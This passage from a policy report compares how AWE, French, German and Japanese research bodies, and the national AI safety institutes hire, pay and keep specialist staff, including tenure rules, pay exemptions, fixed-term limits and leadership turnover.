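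The ministry's nuclear expertise had also decayed, and it relied heavily on seconded AWE staff for specialist knowledge, according to RUSI. It therefore depended on the contractor's employees to help it supervise the contractor. Both the ministry and AWE lacked commercial skills, and they took some time to notice that Mensa's design was immature and that subcontractors were performing poorly.

The shortage extended well beyond the ministry. A site operator has to document its designs, its tests and the source of every part before a regulator will approve a change, and few people know how to prepare that evidence. So few firms could design and build nuclear facilities that AWE, BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce used many of the same ones. In 2020 the ministry's director for nuclear matters told MPs that some of her specialists had 20 to 30 years' experience, but the ministry admitted it did not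 have enough of them. The committee was especially annoyed that auditors had described many of the same mistakes more than 30 years earlier. It asked the ministry to maintain its "corporate memory", because specialists can easily leave for better jobs.

Ministers added to the uncertainty. In 2006 they had expected to decide on a new warhead between 2010 and 2015, but did not decide until 2020. RUSI's analysts thought the delay had probably made it harder for AWE to know what its new buildings were for. They also doubted that the ministry could run AWE better than the consortium had, unless it rebuilt its own skills.

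### A state company with special terms

On 1 July 2021 the Ministry of Defence acquired all the ordinary shares in AWE plc. It aimed to strengthen its relationship with AWE and improve the management of the warhead programme, according to its *AWE plc transferred to the MOD* (2021). The ministry made AWE a non-departmental public body rather than an executive agency like Dstl, so the staff kept their employer and did not become civil servants.

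AWE remains a company and works for the ministry under a contract, so the ministry is both its owner and its main customer. A senior official for warheads handles the customer role, setting the programme and checking progress each month. A separate team, run jointly with UK Government Investments (UKGI), handles the ownership role and looks after AWE's management and finances. The private shareholders used to oversee AWE at board level, and UKGI's *Atomic Weapons Establishment* describes how the government recruited a new chair and board to replace them.

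Unlike most such bodies, AWE does not have to follow the annual limits on civil-service pay awards. According to the framework document, *AWE PLC* (2021), the Treasury and the Cabinet Office agreed to this because of AWE's "unique commercial, skills and operational circumstances". AWE recruits its own staff, negotiates pay with its unions, links pay to performance, and can give senior staff bonuses and long-term incentives.

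AWE's freedom still has limits. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office must agree to its overall pay and rewards system, and AWE must follow the government's approval process for very high salaries. Unless exempt, it must also follow the Cabinet Office's spending controls. The National Audit Office now audits its accounts, and AWE is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which did not apply to it when the consortium owned it.

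### Staff and pay since 2021

AWE has grown quickly under the ministry. Its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) reports 9,238 full-time-equivalent staff for the year to March 2025, 19% more than a year earlier. Engineering and manufacturing staff increased by 23% and business services staff by 20%, but the number of scientists rose by only 7%, to 1,394. Many recruits are at the start of their careers. AWE's *Annual report and financial statements* for the previous year lists about 1,600 outside recruits, including 278 apprentices and 127 graduates. The rise in headcount therefore probably overstates how much skill AWE has gained, because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge that newcomers take years to learn.

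The growth is also weak evidence about whether state ownership helps recruitment. AWE could hire because the government was paying for a new warhead, and its revenue, nearly all of it from the ministry, rose by 18% in the same year.

AWE's freedom over pay has had a modest effect. The median employee received £52,813 in the year to March 2025, including bonuses and benefits, almost the same as at NPL. AWE can pay much more in rare cases, and one employee who was not a director received £477,167. Attrition was 6.4%, below AWE's limit of 8% but above the 4% or so that a Los Alamos scientist reported around 2011.

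AWE's use of this freedom has depended on its managers and unions. In October 2023 AWE offered a 6% raise and refused to negotiate, and 67% of voting members of Prospect, the union for its scientists and engineers, backed a strike. Prospect (2023) complained that AWE was losing graduates to other employers and paying for many expensive contractors. In May 2025 the two sides negotiated a multi-year settlement. Staff got raises of 3.75% to 5.5% in the first year and 0.5 points above inflation in later years, with a right to renegotiate if inflation falls outside 2% to 4%. Prospect (2025) said that the settlement exceeded the civil-service limit for many staff.

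Even so, AWE had 11.9% fewer staff in 2024–25 than it forecast it needed. It then surprised its staff by planning redundancies. In November 2025 it announced a reorganisation covering about 7,000 posts, with 400 to 500 redundancies and 750 new posts to fill, and it later raised the possible redundancies to 800 (Markson, 2026, *AWE staff to strike over redundancy plans*). The ministry said AWE was moving resources towards the skills it needed and would still have about 9,500 employees.

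The way AWE cut and hired staff at the same time could drive away people it wants to keep, though doing both may be sensible when an organisation has too many people in some jobs and too few in others. A Prospect member who had worked there for 46 years told the union that managers would freeze recruitment and then complain of having too few staff (Prospect, *What you told us*, 2026). Prospect members went on strike on 12 March 2026 (ONR site report, 2026).

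Disputes were also common under the consortium. In 2017 members of Unite, another union, held a long series of strikes that they said had seriously disrupted the Trident programme (Unite's *AWE workers to strike for 12 more days*). They were striking over the closure of a pension scheme based on salary and service (Klimes, *AWE workers to strike over DB closure*). State ownership did not reverse the closure, and AWE now offers new staff a pension that depends on investment returns.

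In November 2026 AWE staff at Coulport, the naval weapons depot in Scotland, went on strike over pay along with employees of Babcock and Lockheed Martin. The three companies work there as a joint venture, so AWE is still in business with Lockheed Martin, its former majority owner. About 70 people were involved, and Unite's *Strike action at Coulport naval base after workers reject pay offer* (2026) estimated that the companies could settle the dispute for about £20,000 in total.

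### Delivery and the new warhead

AWE sets itself yearly targets, and its results for 2024–25 were mixed.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones in the business plan | 100% | 94% |
| Priority orders delivered | At least 85% | 63% |
| Availability of the ten most sensitive pieces of equipment | At least 85% | 62% |
| Workforce compared with forecast need | Less than 5% short | 11.9% short |
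| Spending compared with budget | Within 1% | 8.3% under |

The milestone figure was 85% a year earlier, so AWE is getting better at carrying out its plans. It missed the equipment and priority-order targets mostly because its facilities are old, which led to furnace repairs and coolant problems. AWE still relies on those facilities partly because projects such as Mensa and Pegasus were late. The ministry, as the new owner, does not deserve all the blame, but it was already AWE's customer when the delays began.

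The best evidence of improvement is that the regulator, ONR, returned Aldermaston to routine attention in March 2025 after more than ten years, citing better leadership, decision-making and internal challenge. But AWE's internal auditors have given its controls a similar "Limited Assurance" rating every year since the transfer, meaning that the controls work except in some areas with significant weaknesses. The auditors saw progress but thought AWE was still adapting to what the public sector expects.

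The consortium's profit has also gone. In 2024–25 AWE earned a fee of only £2.2 million on revenue of £2.1 billion, about 0.1%.

Astraea, the warhead that will replace the current one, will be the main test. Britain has relied on a single type of warhead for a generation, so few of AWE's staff can have designed one from scratch. AWE has begun to rebuild old skills, and in 2024–25 it carried out some trials it had not done for over a decade. The government has committed £15 billion to the programme. According to *Billions to be spent on Britain's nuclear bomb factory* (2026), by the anti-nuclear campaign group CND, AWE also plans to expand Aldermaston, where the ministry bought 139 acres of neighbouring land in 2026. The ministry is therefore starting another round of large building projects, and it will have to show that it has learned to finish a design before starting construction.

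### Why the American model lasted

A worse contract may explain the difference. The British contract ran for 25 years, while American contracts usually run for five and the government can extend or reopen them according to performance. NNSA used that power at Los Alamos in 2018. But the threat of losing the contract is weaker than it looks in both countries, because few organisations could take over. Cost overruns don't explain the difference, because NNSA has kept its contractors despite their own bad overruns.

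Another possible explanation is the type of contractor. AWE's owners were three companies, whereas universities and nonprofits help to run most of the American laboratories and offer scientists some academic standing. Los Alamos fits this explanation quite well. It returned to an operator without profit-making owners three years before Britain took over AWE, after a partnership that included three companies had failed on safety. Both governments may have been reacting to the same problem. But companies still help to run Livermore, so American officials have not rejected profit-making owners altogether.

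Scale and habit matter too. Ending the American model would mean finding new employers and pensions for tens of thousands of people. Britain had only a few contractor-operated laboratories, and by 2020 it had already ended the arrangement at NPL and the National Nuclear Laboratory.

Pay is probably the most important difference between the two countries. If the American government took over Los Alamos directly, most of its scientists would come under the federal pay ceiling unless Congress made an exception. In Britain the ministry could buy the company, keep the staff in it and exempt them from the civil-service pay limits, so it lost little by removing the contractor. Congress could create a similar state-owned company, but the Department of Energy rejected that idea in 1997. A later British government could withdraw the pay exemption without asking Parliament, because it rests on an agreement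 between the ministry, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office.

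## Public research bodies in France, Germany and Japan

France, Germany and Japan set more of their scientists' employment terms in law than Britain does for AWE. Their main research bodies differ in how close the scientists are to the civil service.

| Body | Legal form | Status of the scientists | How pay is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNRS and Inria, France | Scientific public establishment | Mostly tenured civil servants | National civil-service scales |
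| CEA, France | Industrial and commercial public establishment | Employees under private labour law | By the CEA, within yearly limits from the state |
| PTB, Germany | Federal authority | Civil servants and public employees | Federal law and the public-sector pay agreement |
| Helmholtz centres and Fraunhofer, Germany | Mostly private-law companies and associations | The body's own employees, many on fixed terms | By the body, but as a rule no better than federal pay |
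| RIKEN and AIST, Japan | National research and development agency | The agency's own employees, many on fixed terms at RIKEN | By the agency, under standards that it must publish |

### Tenure at the CNRS and Inria

The CNRS dates from 1939 and covers every field of science, mostly in laboratories that it shares with universities. Inria is much smaller and works on computing and applied mathematics. Both have the legal form that a 1982 law created for scientific establishments, and each has its own budget and president. Over the following years, the government made civil servants of their researchers, who had mostly been contract staff.

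Researchers usually join a French public research body in their early thirties by winning a national competition, which each body runs once a year and opens to all nationalities. At the CNRS, a committee for each discipline judges the applications. Researchers and other staff elect 14 of its 21 members, and the government appoints the other seven. New recruits serve a probationary year and then normally have a post until retirement. The state decides how many people the CNRS may employ, appoints its president and agrees a set of objectives with it every few years, but scientists largely decide whom to hire and what to study. Since 2005 the government has relied more on a separate agency that funds projects to steer research.

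Low pay is the obvious weakness of the French system. The state sets one base value for salaries across the civil service, so only bonuses can raise the pay of machine-learning researchers without also raising that of historians. In 2019 a working group preparing a new research law reported that French researchers started on 63% of the average starting salary for researchers in Europe and the OECD. The government then promised new researchers at least twice the minimum wage. That came to about €3,600 a month before deductions in 2025, far below what large technology companies pay AI researchers in Paris.

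The law, which parliament passed in November 2020, also added ways to hire scientists without immediate tenure. A junior professorship lasts three to six years and leads to a senior tenured post if a committee approves the holder's work. A new postdoctoral contract lasts one to three years, or up to four with a renewal. A "scientific mission" contract has no fixed end date and lasts until its project ends. It avoids the usual rule that a public employer must offer an open-ended contract to anyone it has employed on fixed-term contracts for six years.

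Researchers' unions opposed these routes because they expected tenured posts to be replaced. The junior professorship is the most useful of the routes for hiring outsiders because it lets someone with ten years' experience start at a senior level on a negotiable salary. But the national pay scales apply once the person gets tenure, so an outsider who came for the money has a reason to leave just as the post becomes permanent.

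### The CEA's private-law staff

The French government founded the atomic energy commission, the CEA, in 1945. It is also a public establishment, but of the industrial and commercial type, whose staff work under ordinary labour law. The CEA can hire at any time of year without a national competition and has its own salary grades, but a commission of officials from several ministries must approve the yearly increase in its total pay bill. This control is similar to the British limit on pay awards from which AWE is exempt.

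The CEA's military division designs France's nuclear warheads. Its weapons scientists have worked for about seventy years in a state body that no contractor runs and whose staff are mostly not civil servants. Britain adopted a similar arrangement for AWE only in 2021. Since France stopped nuclear testing in 1996, the division has put two new warheads into service, both based on a design it tried out in the last series of tests, which is good evidence that its staff have kept their skills.

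The CEA's weapons work is weaker evidence for the value of private-law employment. Warhead designers in France, like plutonium specialists in New Mexico, have few other employers, and successive governments have paid for weapons without long interruptions. Turnover at the CEA's civilian electronics and computing laboratories, whose staff get offers from industry, would be a better test.

### German institutes inside and outside the state

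Germany's measurement laboratory, the PTB, dates from 1887 and is the counterpart of NPL and NIST. It is a federal authority under the economics ministry, and its staff are either civil servants or employees on the public-sector pay agreement. Several other ministries have similar institutes that do research for them, for example on public health or materials. A ministry can assign tasks directly to its institutes, which have little say over salaries.

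Most German public research outside the universities takes place in bodies with private legal forms. Most of the Helmholtz Association's eighteen centres, which include large laboratories for particle physics, aerospace and computer security, are limited companies or registered associations. Fraunhofer is a single registered association whose dozens of applied research institutes earn part of their income from companies. Helmholtz, Fraunhofer, Max Planck and Leibniz together employed the equivalent of 100,417 full-time staff in 2024, including 55,353 scientists, according to Keller (2026), *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Dr. Andreas Keller*, testimony to a parliamentary committee by a board member of the education and science union.

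The four German organisations are mostly private in legal form, but most of their money is public. In 2024 the federal and state governments gave them €8.7 billion in basic funding and €3.4 billion for projects, together almost 90% of their budgets. The basic funding is to grow by 3% a year until at least 2030. The federal ministry that funds a centre has to approve its yearly business plan, and the government also has influence through the centre's supervisory board, according to the federal government's bill *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026).

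Most centres with a private legal form voluntarily apply the public-sector pay agreement, as Keller reports. They could in theory negotiate their own salaries, but federal budget law would restrict them.

### The ban on paying better than the state

German budget law bars a body funded mainly by public grants from treating its employees better than comparable federal employees, especially by paying them more. This ban on better treatment (*Besserstellungsverbot*) stops a ministry from avoiding its own pay scales by moving work into a company, and it removes one of the main reasons to create such a company.

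In December 2012 the German parliament loosened the ban on paying staff above the federal scales. The Academic Freedom Act (*Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz*) let the large research organisations and some other bodies, which it listed by name, pay some staff more than those scales allow. The law is mostly about budgets, and it also gave these bodies more freedom to carry money from one year to the next and to move it between purposes.

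The pay exception covers scientists and others who make a substantial contribution to research, but not staff in general administration. Parliament must renew it in each year's budget act. The extra pay must come from non-public money. BIBB's *Merkblatt Besserstellungsverbot* (2023), a leaflet from the federal vocational training institute, also explains this condition to grant recipients. If the federal scale allows €90,000 for a post and a company offers the candidate €130,000, an institute that wants to match the offer must get the other €40,000 from a business contract, a donor or a private foundation.

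This helps Fraunhofer, which works for companies, more than a body that does basic research. The four organisations together have somewhat over €1 billion of non-public income, and most of it is already spent on the work that earned it. The condition would be particularly awkward for a laboratory that tests commercial products, because the firms most willing to pay its experts might be the ones whose products it judges.

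The law also left out the ministries' own institutes, such as the PTB. In May 2012 the federal cabinet decided to seek similar flexibility for them, but any they receive depends on the government's decisions. Their scientists, who are the closest to the state, therefore have the least legal protection from its ordinary pay rules.

Since then the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, has proposed extending the exception to research bodies that depend on project grants. Some of them pay their directors above the public scales, and the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes zur Flexibilisierung von haushaltsrechtlichen Rahmenbedingungen* argued that the ban on such pay was endangering their participation in federal research programmes. In March 2026 the federal government sent parliament its own bill for non-profit bodies with no basic federal funding. The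 bill kept the condition on non-public money, and the government expected no extra cost. The Bundesrat replied that the bill still left out some institutes that the federal government funds heavily.

The union raised a different objection. Keller told the committee not to consider better pay for senior people separately from everyone else's working conditions, because research depends on teams.

### Fixed-term posts in Germany

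German law gives research employers an unusually wide right to offer temporary contracts. A scientist can normally spend up to six years on fixed terms before a doctorate and six after it, and longer in medicine. Contracts tied to outside project money can continue beyond that. The limits should force an employer to decide whether to keep a scientist, but the employer can still let the scientist go.

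Keller calculated from an official monitoring report that 58.7% of scientists in the main pay grades of the four organisations, excluding doctoral students, had fixed-term contracts in 2024. In the lowest of those grades the share was 80.8%, and at Max Planck it was 95.8%. A government-commissioned evaluation found that 47% of fixed-term contracts at research institutes outside the universities ran for a year or less in 2020, and 16% for under six months.

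The union has campaigned against such contracts, and the federal and state governments have told Max Planck in particular that it needs to act. In 1976 only 15.7% of its scientists were on fixed terms, according to research by the historian Ariane Leendertz that Keller cites. At first the society wanted fixed-term contracts to stop its staff from ageing and blocking posts. By about 2000 it also wanted junior scientists on fixed terms so that it could close old departments and attract directors from abroad by offering them as many vacant posts as possible.

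One-year contracts may suit basic research, where a department can end when its director retires, but they suit a standing advisory laboratory much less well. The government needs someone who remembers why the last three evaluations disagreed, and a person on one-year contracts is likely to have left.

### Japan's research agencies

Until 2001, many of Japan's state laboratories were parts of ministries. The government then began turning them into "independent administrative agencies", with their own legal personality and managers. One of the first was AIST, a large industrial technology laboratory that the industry ministry formed by merging fifteen institutes. RIKEN, a research institute dating from 1917 that works mainly in the natural sciences, became an agency in 2003. A minister sets multi-year goals for each agency, funds it with a grant and judges the results.

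AIST's staff kept their civil-service status until 2005. Agencies could then recruit their own staff, but the government still controlled their funding, and from 2006 it required them to cut personnel costs by at least 5% over five years. Robitzski's *Many Japanese Scientists' Jobs at Risk from Labor Law Loophole* reports that Japan wanted to expand research at institutes such as RIKEN but was reluctant to add many permanent employees to the state payroll. The institutes instead hired scientists on fixed-term contracts, with lower salaries and fewer benefits.

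In 2015 the Japanese government put its research bodies into a new category, national research and development agencies. It lengthened their planning periods from 3–5 years to 5–7 years because research takes longer to judge than most public services. A year later it gave three of them, RIKEN, AIST and the materials institute NIMS, a further status that lets them offer higher pay to scientists of international standing. The other agencies have to justify their salaries by comparison with the civil service and the private sector, which makes an exceptionally high offer hard to defend.

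The 2016 reform addressed a real problem, but mostly for a few prominent people. By contrast, RIKEN's union estimated that nearly 80% of the institute's researchers and clerical workers were on fixed-term contracts, according to Japan Press Weekly, which is close to the Japanese Communist Party.

### The ten-year rule at RIKEN

Since April 2013, Japanese workers on fixed-term contracts with the same employer for more than five years have had the right to ask for a permanent contract. Employers in research said five years was too short. A year later, parliament raised the threshold to ten years for researchers, according to the Science Council of Japan (2022), the national body that represents scientists. Because the count started in April 2013, the first researchers would have reached ten years in April 2023.

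RIKEN wrote a ten-year limit on total service into its employment rules. Japan Press Weekly reported that the limit covered more than 2,100 people in RIKEN's laboratories, and that RIKEN had withdrawn an earlier plan for dismissals after the union, opposition politicians and the education minister became involved.

In September 2022, RIKEN (2022) counted 203 employees under the ten-year rule whose contracts would end on 31 March 2023. Another 177 people, 50 of them part-time, worked in 42 laboratories that would close when their projects ended. RIKEN said all the contracts were ending because the projects were ending. The union, which went on strike, said RIKEN was dismissing people to avoid giving them permanent jobs.

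Both explanations can be true, because RIKEN chose the length of its projects as well as the limit on service. Not all of the 380 necessarily left, since some could win other posts at RIKEN, but closing 42 laboratories at once would be a serious loss for most institutes. Technicians and younger researchers leave along with a laboratory's leader, and they take any knowledge they hadn't written down.

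Other employers did much the same. A government survey in 2023 found 19,047 people under the ten-year rule, according to Science Japan. Of these, 755 worked at national research agencies and most of the rest at universities. Of the organisations surveyed, 68.7% limited contract renewals or total years of service. Half had their own way to move people to permanent posts, so the rule did not necessarily force people out.

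RIKEN still hires many scientists on fixed-term contracts. RIKEN's *Seeking a few Postdoctoral Researchers, Contract Researchers, Technical Staffs I or II* (2024) offers one-year contracts, renewable for up to five years in total, though RIKEN may adjust the maximum. RIKEN's *Seeking a few postdoctoral researchers* offers the same terms for jobs that start in the year from April 2027. People who leave after five years do not reach the ten-year threshold. A five-year limit is fairly ordinary for postdoctoral researchers, but the 2024 notice also applies it to contract researchers.

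The right to a permanent job set employers a deadline but gave them no money for permanent posts. An agency with a shrinking or uncertain grant cannot be sure it can pay a scientist for another 25 years, so the safe choice is to end the contract in the tenth year. Parliament could have attached funding for permanent posts to the rule. Instead, it doubled the threshold from five years to ten, which gave institutes five more years of a scientist's work but made the loss larger when the scientist left.

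### Where the three countries put their AI institutes

All three governments have set up a body to study the safety of AI models, and all three began with staff from existing organisations.

France opened its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. Its mission is to bring together existing national bodies, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). There are four: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, the government's digital regulation experts at PEReN, and the measurement and testing laboratory LNE (LNE, 2025). The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security leads INESIA, according to Indiplomacy's report on the launch. The institute has no legal personality of its own (Wählisch, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, 2026).

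Forming INESIA from existing public bodies was quick and cheap, and it gave the government people who already knew how to test software. LNE had been measuring AI for more than fifteen years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations in areas such as language, images and robotics. But staff still work for the member bodies, on those bodies' terms. To hire a specialist in frontier models, INESIA has to persuade Inria to use one of its recruitment competitions or temporary contracts, or persuade LNE, an industrial establishment like the CEA, to fit the person into its pay structure. A member can also move its people to other work.

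Japan created its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), an agency under the industry ministry. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The five include RIKEN and AIST, two of the three agencies that may offer higher pay to leading scientists. IPA, which houses the institute's secretariat, does not have that freedom. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is an executive at the insurance group Sompo, according to a paper from Japan's Cabinet Office. Borrowing someone from industry is a practical way round public salaries, but an institute that describes itself as neutral has to be careful about such ties.

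The Japan AI Safety Institute has far fewer staff and far less money than its British and American counterparts, according to the Cabinet Office paper. More than a year after it opened, the institute listed developing in-house capabilities for evaluating AI among its future tasks (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). Until then, it had mainly produced guides to testing methods and worked with other countries' institutes. The Legal Wire put its staff at roughly 30. The government's draft AI plan proposed doubling that number at once, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The prime minister has talked of about 200, close to the size of the British institute, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

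Growing from 30 to 200 staff is difficult within a host agency that has to justify its salaries against civil-service pay. Borrowing people from ministries, companies and the five related organisations would be the easiest way and would be quick, but borrowed staff normally return to their employers after a few years.

Germany approved its institute much later, through its National Security Council on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the country had promised to support such bodies. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes a "virtual" institute that started with staff from the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. The government announced on 31 August that this first phase would be in Berlin. It has promised a larger institute in a second phase, but on 27 October it still had no concrete plans for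 long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

The two host authorities can provide people quickly, but both also enforce rules. The Federal Network Agency is the centre of Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI law. A developer might therefore refuse to show the institute an unreleased model, for fear that the agency would use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the regulators. Wählisch worries instead that the institute could find a serious danger that no authority would have to act on. A rule on which findings go to the regulators would have to address both concerns.

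For the second phase, Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company that the federal government owns entirely. The precedent is SPRIND, a federal company that funds risky inventions. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay above the federal scales when it has compelling reasons, and to carry over 30% of its yearly federal money. Pralle and colleagues stress that parliament has to grant such freedoms, because they do not come with the company form. The government would still appoint the new company's director, give it instructions and have full access to information.

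Bitkom, the digital industry association, makes a similar proposal in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026). It asks for at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, with the money released only as the institute hires top experts. It wants the government to first find a technical director with an international reputation and let that person build the founding team. Other German proposals start at about €60 million a year.

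Bitkom's members include nearly all the large technology companies, so its demand for an institute without regulatory powers is partly self-interested. Its argument about hiring is sounder. It expects experts to come mainly for the mission, the speed of the work and good colleagues, but only if salaries exceed the public scales. The 2012 pay exception wouldn't allow those salaries, because it requires private money and a German AI institute would presumably be federally funded. Without an exemption like SPRIND's, a new federal company would face much the same pay limits as a Helmholtz centre.

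### What kept staff and what kept outsiders away

Early permanent posts seem to have done the most to keep scientists for decades. The CNRS offers them to people in their early thirties, and the CEA has kept a weapons design team even though testing has permanently stopped. Permanent posts also make an employer much less flexible. The CNRS can't easily replace specialists in a declining field with specialists in a growing one, and by the time retirements allow it to, the growing field may have changed.

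Fixed terms gave RIKEN and Max Planck a steady supply of young scientists, many from abroad, but most of them then had to leave. Evaluating AI models probably takes less time to learn than designing American warheads. If it took as long, RIKEN's limits would force people out at about the point when they were most valuable. The skill also goes out of date faster, so an AI institute might reasonably combine permanent posts for people who design the tests and keep the records with fixed terms for people who bring recent experience from companies.

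Salary has been the main barrier to recruiting outsiders in mid-career, and changing the laboratories' legal form has done little to remove it. Germany's Helmholtz centres are companies and associations, yet nearly all their money is still subject to the ban on paying staff more than comparable federal employees. Japan moved its laboratories out of the ministries in 2001 but waited fifteen years before allowing three of them to pay exceptional scientists more. In France, yearly recruitment competitions add a delay, which gives a good engineer with another offer another reason to turn the job down.

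In France, a tenured Inria researcher can take several years' leave to work for a company or start one, and then return to the same civil-service career. This is similar to entrepreneurial leave at the American national laboratories. It could bring back people who have trained frontier models, provided that the state keeps them away from evaluations of their former employer. It does not help the state recruit engineers who went straight from university into industry, because they have no public post to return to.

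## How the British and American AI institutes hire now

Britain and the United States announced AI institutes in November 2023, before France, Germany or Japan had one, and placed them inside government departments. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a meeting that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The American institute, now called CAISI, belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Neither is run by a contractor, so they are a fairly direct test of whether a state can employ frontier AI experts itself.

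It can be hard to tell from outside why a researcher left one of these institutes after eighteen months. The researcher may have wanted more money, reached the end of a fixed term, or stopped believing that politicians would not interfere with the work. Higher pay would help only with the first. Both institutes pay less than AI companies do, but AISI's more serious weakness is short tenure and CAISI's is political exposure.

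### Staff and budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had over 100 technical staff in June 2026, according to its job advertisement *Chief Research Officer*, which called them the world's largest government technical team working on AI safety and security. The whole institute probably has about 200 people, the figure Japan's prime minister mentioned with Britain in mind.

CAISSI is much smaller than AISI. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. If CAISSI spent its whole budget on salaries at the federal ceiling of $197,200, it could employ only 50 people, with nothing left for benefits or computing.

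In its spending agreement for fiscal 2026, Congress set aside $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement as a whole, and up to $10 million for CAISSI. Some sources give CAISSI's budget as $55 million a year, which would be about two thirds of AISI's, but they seem to be using the figure for NIST's wider AI work. The $10 million is a better measure of what the centre can spend on hiring, though it somewhat understates the expertise available to CAISSI, which can also draw on colleagues elsewhere in NIST.

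AISI's budget is growing. The Associated Press comparison implies that it was about $80 million, or £60 million at $1.35 to the pound. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October. If AISI spent that evenly over three years, its annual budget would rise by about two thirds.

### Pay

AISI pays its technical staff a civil-service salary plus a technical allowance, which is often nearly as large. AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers who study how to control AI agents, lists five levels of pay:

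| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Suppose AISI offers an engineer £110,000 at level 5, made up of a £61,620 base and a £48,380 allowance. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the base, or £17,851, to a civil-service pension. If the allowance counted too, the contribution would be £31,867. The engineer gets a good salary but a pension suited to a much more junior job. The offer makes sense for someone who plans to stay for two years, but it gives engineers much less reason to stay for twenty.

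The allowance lets AISI pay much more than the ordinary civil service scales without raising them. The institute places these jobs outside the government's special pay framework for digital and data specialists because it says the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI. Base salary stops rising at level 6, so anyone promoted to level 7 gets the whole raise as allowance.

At $1.35 to the pound, AISI's £145,000 is about $196,000, almost exactly the American federal pay ceiling. NIST's pay bands, which cover CAISSI's staff, stop at that ceiling, so CAISSI can offer its best technical people about as much as AISI does. The ceiling probably hurts CAISSI more, because AI companies generally pay more in the United States than in London. Still, AISI has recruited over 100 technical people at roughly the salaries CAISSI is allowed to pay, which suggests that CAISSI's budget and instability limit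 its hiring more than its salary scale does.

The British government has offered much higher pay at the very top. In June 2026 it advertised for a chief research officer, to lead AISI jointly with its director, at £230,000 to £240,000. The pension contribution was £66,631, or 28.97% of £230,000, so the whole salary counts towards the pension. That contribution alone is more than the total pay of a new recruit at the bottom of level 3. At the same exchange rate, the salary is over $300,000, which no ordinary post at CAISI could match.

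Besides pay, AISI advertises access to several frontier models before their release, plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish, and freedom to do research without pressure to make a product. American national laboratories rely on the same attractions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. They give no figures on how many candidates turned AISI down, which would be a better measure of whether its pay is high enough.

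### Fast hiring and short terms

AISI sped up its hiring by avoiding open competition. AI companies often take about a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 AISI told the commission that it needed to work at closer to the companies' pace, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it wanted.

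The commission could already exempt individual appointments from open competition. For AISI it tried new "class approvals", each covering a small number of appointments that meet agreed conditions. The conditions specify the type of role and how AISI must choose people, including several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitors how AISI uses the approvals. After AISI improved its processes and reporting, the commission raised the number of exceptions the ministry could make. It has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

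This is good regulation, because open competition is meant to prevent patronage, and a panel of engineers who make a candidate solve technical problems probably prevents it at least as well as a public advertisement does. The commission also publishes the senior appointments it approves by exception. But its account of the pilot comes from the two organisations that designed the pilot, and includes no figures on how well the recruits did or how long they stayed.

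The drawback is that an exception normally lasts no more than two years, so the people AISI recruited at the start of the pilot in 2024 began to reach the limit in 2026. To stay, they have to win a post in open competition or get the commission to agree to an extension. Some American defence laboratories have a better arrangement, with six-year terms that can lead straight to permanent posts.

AISI doesn't seem to have published its turnover rate or the share of its temporary recruits who became permanent, so outsiders can't tell how much expertise it loses to the two-year limit. The institute may be able to replace people easily while its reputation is high. This would be harder if companies raised their pay, or if several experienced testers reached the limit in the same few months.

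The most senior posts have also turned over. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had played a leading part in building the institute and remains its vice-chair. She also advises the government's AI Taskforce and holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. AISI therefore keeps some of her knowledge but has lost her daily supervision. The government asked applicants for chief research officer to expect to stay for at least one year. That is a minimum with no contractual force, but it is very short for someone who is supposed to set the institute's scientific direction.

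CAISI's record is worse. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Losing two directors in four months is also a turnover problem, but it has little to do with pay or contract length, since a longer term of appointment would not have stopped the department from firing the first director.

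### Conflicts of interest

Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them, and many will go back. AISI's short terms speed up this movement. This helps AISI because a tester who left a company last year knows how its models are trained, but it also means that staff may be judging a past employer, a future one, or both.

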